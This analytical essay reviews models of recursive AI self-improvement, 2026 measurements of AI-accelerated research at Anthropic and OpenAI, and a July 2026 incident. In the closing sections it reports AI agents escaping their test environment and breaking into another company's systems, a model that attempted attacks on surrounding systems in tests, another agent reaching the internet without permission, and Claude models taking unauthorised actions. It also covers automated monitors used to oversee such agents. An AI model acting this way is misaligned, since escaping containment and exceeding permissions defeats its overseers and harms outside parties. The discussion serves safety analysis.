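In the simple equation, growth faster than exponential always ends in a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that this is not true in general. Suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

The logarithm of *A* is roughly its number of digits. Under this equation the number of digits grows exponentially, so *A* squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. *A* eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it never reaches infinity, because that would take infinitely many squarings and each takes the same time.

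The same idea gives a general test for a finite-time singularity. The time *A* needs to rise by a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed of growth at that point. A finite-time singularity occurs only if these times, added up from the start to infinity, have a finite total. Ord thinks *A* log *A* could describe a population of AI researchers in which everyone becomes slightly more productive as the population grows. Kurzweil preferred this formula for much the same reason, and because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the formula works only within narrow limits, and duplicated effort could easily slow growth below it.

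Ord's more important result concerns generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. The equations so far treat progress as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite at the end of the year, though the gains could be enormous.

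To reach infinity by a definite date, the process must complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Ord proves that this is enough to produce a finite-time singularity, provided that the gains add up without limit, which they can do even while getting smaller. If generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, there is no singularity even if every round multiplies *A* by an enormous number, because the sum of those times is infinite. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, there is a singularity even with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

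In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets the condition. The speed of computers was doubling about every two years. If AI systems took over improving computers, each doubling would make them think twice as fast, so the next one would take half as long. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, which adds up to 4 years. Ord calls this an instructive toy model and lists what it leaves out, including the growing amounts of labour and money that each improvement in chips has required.

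It also requires absurd speeds quite early. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, and each would have to include designing, building and switching on the new computers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same conclusion as Ord with a different argument. In their model, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, however short, rules out a finite-time singularity.

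Preventing a singularity may barely change when superintelligence arrives. Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's sequence can take less than a month. The first five doublings happen on schedule, and the rest take a month each. Computers become a thousand times faster after 4.3 years instead of 4.0. If the minimum is a year, it takes 11 years. The minimum time per doubling therefore matters much more than whether the curve would otherwise have reached infinity, and a mandatory waiting period between generations would work by raising that minimum.

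### How the fast phase would end

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement could become arbitrarily short. Some already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that surrounds it. But that software is a small part of what makes the system capable, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Improving the training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades.

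Eth and Davidson had considered the same obstacle and were more optimistic about overcoming it. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. This is Solomonoff's reasoning applied to training, and it has the same weakness, because it works only if the runs keep getting shorter for ever, which Eth and Davidson do not claim would happen. Still, their argument makes it plausible that training time would delay an explosion in software without preventing it.

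Ord sketches a likely course for self-improvement. At first people do the research and *A* grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over, generation times fall and *A* grows faster than exponentially. He expects this fast phase to end once generation times approach their minimum. *A* would then grow exponentially again, but at the pace of machines, until it approached some ceiling and levelled off. He gives no dates. He also assumes that each round improves *A* by a constant proportion, which he finds plausible but cannot show.

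A speed-up without an explosion could be nearly as important. If AI made research ten times faster, people would see a decade of progress every year. Ord also doubts that anyone could recognise a real explosion from measurements over a limited period, because whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the entire future course of the curve. Growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months would look explosive, but it would not lead to a singularity if that pattern continued.

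### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are far too ambitious. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but rejects the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude beyond ours. By his standards, even doubling every two years is too slow to count as an explosion, since a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He may be right about that, but growth at that rate would still produce superintelligence.

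Thorstad starts from the principle that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He argues that rapid growth often slows down, citing world population as an example. In 1960 three researchers fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a good reason not to extend a curve without knowing what drives it, but it does not show that AI progress will level off soon, because we can't infer anything about AI research from the reasons people have fewer children.

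Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold. He adds that using AIs as researchers would not help, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

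The models already include this difficulty as *β*. The outcome depends on how it compares with the extra labour, and here the chip example is less damaging than it looks. An eighteenfold rise in effort is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. This gives a returns ratio of about 5, within the range of 5 to 7 that Eth and Davidson quote for computer hardware. If chips had supplied their own researchers, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the need for them. However, much of the extra money went on equipment rather than people, so labour alone would have achieved less.

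Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. This is a strong objection to unlimited acceleration, but Ord considers even a tenfold speed-up dangerous, and a cap on speed doesn't restrict how far AI can eventually go. Physical constraints may do so. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chan and colleagues agree that such limits must eventually push the returns ratio below 1. They disagree with Thorstad mainly about how much progress would come first.

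His final objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo ratings, which measure players' skill. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

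Ord's paper contains a partial answer. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence. This uncertainty weakens both Thorstad's evidence and any claim that intelligence is growing exponentially. Defenders would do better to measure how much an improved system helps with AI research, because the feedback depends on that.

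Thorstad is more persuasive on Chalmers, whose evidence for proportionate gains was the example of Turing and the computer. Thorstad notes that this example comes from the start of the field, when easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, in which case the example is about design ability rather than intelligence. Thorstad also argues that Bostrom describes plausible ways to improve an early AI system, such as training it on a larger library, but doesn't show that such improvements would continue for long enough. These criticisms show that the philosophical case was incomplete, and estimates of the returns ratio are still too imprecise to complete it.

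### Can researchers do without more computers?

The bottleneck objection is more precise when the scarce input is computing power. AI researchers need computers to run the experiments that test their ideas. If a company suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no new computers, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of computers by thinking harder. If it is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI research and gets opposite answers from two economic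 models. In the basic model, labour easily replaces computing power. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on frontier AI models, the elasticity is close to zero. The estimates rest on little data, and the outcome depends almost entirely on which economic model is right.

Even a moderate shortage could set a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the economists' argument with a standard formula in which the elasticity is about 0.8. An unlimited number of godlike AI researchers would then speed up progress in software by a factor of only about 30. Giving labour *L* and computing power *C* equal weight produces roughly that figure:

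research output = (½*L*^−0.2 + ½*C*^−0.2)^−5

As *L* grows without limit, its term shrinks toward zero and research output approaches 2⁵, or 32, times *C*. Near that limit, better AI adds little to research output, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress would be very fast for a short time and then slow down.

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which removes the limit, and they admit that this assumption is important. Returns still diminish sharply in their calculation, where replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast raises labour 900-fold but speeds up progress only about 15-fold.

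Eth and Davidson give several reasons why computing power might matter less than it seems to. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and predict how large ones will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time could plan experiments better, catch mistakes before running them and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. They could also focus on improvements that need few experiments, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

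Reducing the computing power each experiment needs may not be enough. If each new frontier model requires proportionately larger experiments, efficiency gains reduce the computing needs of models and experiments by the same factor, and the shortage remains. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software-only explosion would then be impossible. They describe the evidence as mixed, since small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already make useful predictions from very small ones. Experiments could settle much of this. For instance, a company could give some teams far less computing power than others and compare their progress.

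Throughout this dispute, the modellers hold the number of computers constant to isolate the effect of software. In reality, companies are building data centres as fast as they can. A shortage of computing power could therefore rule out a sudden explosion in software but only limit AI progress to the pace of construction. The shortage would prevent superintelligence only if hardware stopped improving and people stopped building it before there was enough computing power to reach superintelligence.

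### Where the growth would level off

Every self-improvement process must eventually stop, because a given set of computers can only do so much. Whether superintelligence emerges depends on how high that limit is, and the pace of improvement up to the limit affects only when it emerges.

Chalmers doubted that humans are near the limit of intelligence, and Eth and Davidson likewise see no good reason for the limit to be just above the first systems that can do all AI research. By a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood. Developers were using nearly a hundred times as many to train the largest models in early 2025, yet those models could not replace human researchers. If the estimate is about right, much more efficient training must be possible.

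Davidson and Houlden go further and argue that the brain is far from the limit, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and do not live long enough to learn more. The two guess that software could improve by a factor of between a million and 10 million billion after AI takes over the research, though they call this a massive uncertainty. In their model, growth slows long before it stops. If the returns ratio starts at 1.2 and falls evenly to zero over a ten-billionfold improvement, it drops below 1 after only about a fiftyfold improvement, and progress slows from then on.

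Ord takes the possibility of a low ceiling more seriously. Neural networks may fall far short of the best intelligence the same computers could support. Training data may lack information that people never write down. Much recent progress has come from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and AI systems may stop improving at tasks where it cannot. Chan and colleagues add that research in fields like biology may have to wait for slow and expensive results from the real world. Progress could then run away in some abilities and stall in others, which Chalmers called a correlation obstacle.

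A misleading measure could hide such an outcome. Suppose *A* is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a certain set of tasks, *A* goes to infinity, and a finite-time singularity has literally occurred. Ord points out that the system might still be unable to learn new skills or have original ideas. In that case, it would not be superintelligent.

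If the ceiling is well above the human level, superintelligence arrives before progress levels off. If the ceiling is lower, self-improvement stops before superintelligence, but the stop is permanent only if the ceiling applies to every possible method. A limit on neural networks or training data would leave other methods to try, and there might be many researchers to try them. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could already run the equivalent of at least a million researchers. A plateau at that level would last only until one of these systems or a human researcher found a way past it.

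## AI research done by AI in 2026, and what it still depends on

The growth models describe what would happen if AI systems did all the research behind better AI. No company had reached that point by December 2026, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published unusually detailed figures on its progress. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In September, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), an account of Anthropic's stock-market filing.

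### What the two percentages measure

The 26 per cent comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people were still supervising the work that Claude led. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the share of AI-led work, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power as three things the public should be able to track. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Until they do, the worry remains that a model may overrate models like itself.

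An earlier experiment gives some idea of how serious that worry is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed several models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which had been shown how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time, so the judge evidently did not prefer Claude whatever it suggested. But Anthropic had picked the first 129 moments because the researchers were wrong, so the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude had better judgement than they did.

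Claude's share of the work can also rise without Claude taking over anything people used to do. If people lead 100 projects and Claude starts leading 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done, its share rises from zero to 26 per cent. Anthropic reports that Claude does such extra work. In April 2026, for example, it made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

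Anthropic traces the lines of code merged into its main codebase back to whoever wrote them. Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the lines merged in May. This figure is conservative, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that ordinary software generates automatically. But it doesn't measure whether the code was worth writing. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

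The volume of code supports that argument. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. The filing gives a figure of over 45 times for the third quarter. If the two counts are comparable, output rose more than fivefold in one quarter, but nobody thinks Anthropic's research sped up that much. The company itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have more ideas than they can pursue.

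Staff surveys don't settle the matter either. In a March poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a similar survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

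Controlled tests are more informative about what Claude can do. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the result. In May 2025 Claude made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In a more open-ended test, Claude agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two people spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

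Li and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every human workday. However, an agent can run for days without finding anything useful. OpenAI also noted that it had more computing power than before and that people still steered the work. Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a comparable figure, but in May 2025 it announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models write and test programs, had improved the software used to train Gemini and cut the training time by 1 per cent. That is recursive self-improvement in a strict sense, though on a very small scale.

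### Whether progress has sped up

METR staff tried to measure progress itself by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's main index of capability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

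The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, which suit AI best. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than the similar index from Epoch AI, which puts more weight on mathematics. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers.

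AI progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On Epoch AI's own index, the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, when AI systems contributed little to research, because people had found a better method. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the doubling it found at Anthropic came on top of this earlier one.

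Shortly before these measurements, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record contained no instance of the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described. He wrote that attempts at self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that every major advance in AI design had come from people. He also pointed to smooth growth, and to research spending that rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025 while the yearly gain on a well-known test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

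The last two arguments both have problems. The test has a maximum score, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. El Louadi drew his smooth curve by using a known formula to convert growth in training compute into expected performance, so the curve cannot show progress that comes from anything else. His point about autonomy has held up better. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. El Louadi was right that nobody had seen an intelligence explosion, but that did not rule out AI speeding up research while people were still in charge of it, which it apparently did within a year.

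### How much came from algorithms

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so a company can improve its models by increasing either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, about the amount developers were already using for the largest models in early 2025. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

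This affects estimates of how much AI must be helping. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computers takes nine times as much labour. If algorithms had instead supplied four-fifths of the growth, which is closer to Kaplan's view, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast, and that would take about five times as much labour.

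Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, partly because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. But estimates of how labour converts into progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that about five times the labour would double overall progress, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implied around forty times. On any of these figures, a large increase in labour has produced a modest increase in progress, most likely because the researchers were short of computers. Kaplan, too, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

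### Why an early explosion is hard to recognise

A company that gives its researchers a much better tool may speed up once and then continue at a new steady pace, whereas in an intelligence explosion the pace would keep rising. A single measured doubling is consistent with either, and even the doubling has been hard to agree on. In August Anthropic publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had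 already crossed the company's early-warning line.

Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer would need to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, progress comes in separate improvements that arrive at random times. The average wait between improvements stays constant in steady growth and shrinks in an explosion. For example, if each improvement doubles capability and the average wait for the first is 4.5 months, the next average waits in an explosion are about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. But any single wait can easily be half or double its average by chance, so the observer learns very little from four or five of them.

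The table gives their results for an observer who notices every improvement immediately, knows the starting rate and the exact acceleration to look for, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error. "Months left" is the average time until the model's finite-time singularity.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Months elapsed | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
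| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer gets a useful warning if progress consists of many small steps, because the luck averages out, but with a few large steps the warning comes almost at the end. A real observer would usually do worse, since nobody knows the starting rate exactly and outsiders see finished AI systems rather than individual ideas. Evaluators inside a company could do better by looking at things the model leaves out, such as how researchers spend their time.

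Li and colleagues also work out when a government would have to act. If each improvement is a doubling and a response takes twelve months to prepare, the government has to start while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time. In their example, doublings take 4.5 months at the outset, so it would already be too late. They present these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts, but a government that waits for proof of an explosion could still use up most of the time it has to respond.

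### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasters looking at this evidence disagree by more than a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published in November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

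Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result, with the acceleration compounding, would bring superintelligence within a year. She does not treat the extrapolation as certain, and it ignores any obstacles that might arise. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This does not rule out a less obvious one.

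Patel's reason is suggestive but limited, because a computer can check a proof with little time or computing power, whereas testing a new training method on a frontier model may take weeks and many chips. The wide spread of dates is also roughly what the growth equations imply. Li and colleagues take a published range for the returns ratio and calculate when the singularity would come if the ratio is above 1. The median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. If the ratio is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates, but very slowly, so a small disagreement about the ratio can produce a large disagreement about the date.

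Even Erdil's median date is only fourteen years away. The forecasters disagree mainly about when full automation will come, and all of them assume that companies can keep buying computers.

### Chips, electricity and money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) gives later plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. This means their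 businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover what they are building, so the rest has to come from savings, lenders or shareholders.

Spending on this scale could stop abruptly. El Louadi considers the boom a speculative bubble and calls AI chips "digital lettuce", a phrase from the economist David McWilliams, because they lose value so fast. If investors came to agree, companies would cancel data centres, and AI developers that depend on outside money might fail. Alphabet and Meta would probably survive, since they could balance their books by building less.

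A crash would leave in place the existing data centres, the trained models and the people who know how to improve them. Chips lose value mainly because better ones replace them, so if better ones stopped coming, the old ones would stay useful for longer. After the telecoms crash of 2001, the fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and other companies bought the capacity cheaply. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times. A new crash could well delay the trend by several years without ending it. Governments that saw a military advantage in AI might also fund it themselves.

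A break in the chip supply would be harder to work around, because money could not fix it quickly. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and a war there could halt production for years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If no new chips appeared for five years, and this cut the rate to threefold because researchers could no longer expand their experiments, efficiency would still rise about 240-fold. At the sixfold rate, that gain would take a little over three years. Algorithms would therefore be roughly two years behind schedule, and developers would also have lost five years of hardware growth.

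The threefold rate is a guess. If experiments have to grow with frontier models, which Chan and colleagues think possible, progress might almost stop until the factories reopened. In either case, it could resume if the factories were rebuilt.

Anthropic lists the expansion of power grids among the things that might hold AI back, along with chip production and a sudden loss of chips or power. Slow grid expansion delays new data centres, but a severe power shortage would also shut down existing ones, which a chip embargo would not. The shortage would have to be widespread, because companies can move computing work between regions. Power also costs them much less than the chips it runs, so they can usually outbid other customers for it or build their own plants.

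Progress might jump suddenly when any such interruption ended. Researchers would have spent those years finding ways to do more with the computers they had. When new chips arrived, they could apply those methods to far more hardware at once, and for a while progress might be faster than before the interruption.

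## The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and its effect on development

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a reason to slow down voluntarily after AI agents it was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI found the agents on 20 July and disclosed the incident the next day. Vinge had predicted that people would keep building AI even if they feared the result. The danger fell far short of the one he had in mind, but the incident was public and happened at a leading company while AI companies were racing one another, so the response to it is some of the best evidence available on his claim.

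### Which runs stopped

Most of the dates come from two OpenAI statements, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). Much of the work that stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

| Work | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research | Right after the incident | In stages over the following weeks |
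| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | Late July | After two weeks |
| A larger reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra | No date given | 28 August |
| Astra work below a new security standard | 7 August | In stages, with much still paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No date given | Still on hold on 1 September |

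*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) gives the late-July date, which means the two-week pause was over by the time OpenAI described it in August.

The large training run that OpenAI held back was meant for the successors to GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September. It was separate from Astra's own training, some of which stopped for two weeks and then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. In August OpenAI called the large run the largest it had planned, but it later said it had "restarted" the run, so it is unclear whether training had begun before the hold. If the hold started on the day of the disclosure, it lasted 38 days.

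The incident was only one cause of the longer hold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the July incident, so OpenAI was responding to two dangers at once. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the hold.

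Much of OpenAI's work continued, including smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the break-in. That model is the only thing the company is known to have given up.

As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI had earlier promised in its safety policy to "halt further development" if a model had critical capabilities, until it had specified safeguards to match. This was also a promise of delay, though it sounded stronger, and OpenAI itself judged when it had met the condition. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the critical level, and it released Astra two days later.

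### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to watch all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a monitor raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

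If all of OpenAI's computing carried this monitoring overhead, the company would have about a sixth less computing power for everything else. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a little over five weeks of progress would make up the loss. The delay would not grow in later years, even though the overhead would continue. The real delay should be shorter, since much of OpenAI's computing is not monitored in this way.

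### Astra's release and a second pause

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, just over six weeks after disclosing the incident. Paying customers were to follow within days. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it did not give the original release date, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was.

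The delay did bring some improvement. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong in July, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor, and called this serious.

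On 20 September another OpenAI agent under test reached the internet without permission. Kahn concludes that the August improvements had not been enough. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether, a broader but shorter halt than the one in July. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

The second incident was much milder than the first, so a shorter pause is not surprising. Both times, OpenAI restarted once it had new controls in place. If a pause lasts as long as the repair takes, a fault that engineers could not find might stop the work for much longer. A company might also be tempted to resume work without finding the fault.

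### What rival companies did

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed its own safeguards. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions during outside tests. Most of the paused training had resumed by then.

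In the simple prisoner's dilemma, a company that expects its rival to race should race too. OpenAI paused anyway, so competition does not rule out a unilateral delay of a few weeks. The pause may have set OpenAI back little, and the company had its own reasons for it. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. A company preparing to sell shares to the public also has an interest in preventing another accidental attack.

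AI development elsewhere continued much as before. On 2 September, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause. Meta had disclosed in early August that one of its models had hacked an outside system, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). It still released a new model about a month later. According to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), Anthropic began offering business customers limited access to Mythos 5, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, in the week OpenAI announced its slowdown.

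Model releases have not visibly slowed since the incident. The newsletter codingwithroby counted five frontier models in the first sixteen days of July, just before the incident, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all launched new models or updates in the first week of September. But most of the training for the September models was probably finished before the incident, so releases are a poor measure of the pauses' effect. Any effect would appear later and be hard to detect. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but that finding covers roughly a year, and pausing some of the training for a few weeks would barely change it.

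OpenAI may have lost some ground to its competitors. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on which Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals. Neither source shows that the pause caused this. If it did, this is a small example of others getting ahead when one developer holds back, as Vinge warned.

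### A delay of weeks, or the start of something larger

On the evidence so far, the incident delayed some training by two weeks and one large run by perhaps five, and stopped only one model. Interruptions of that length are not unusual in the industry. In April, Anthropic had frozen all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month because it was producing flawed ones faster than it could check them. Claude Fable 5 had just returned from a 19-day government suspension at the start of July.

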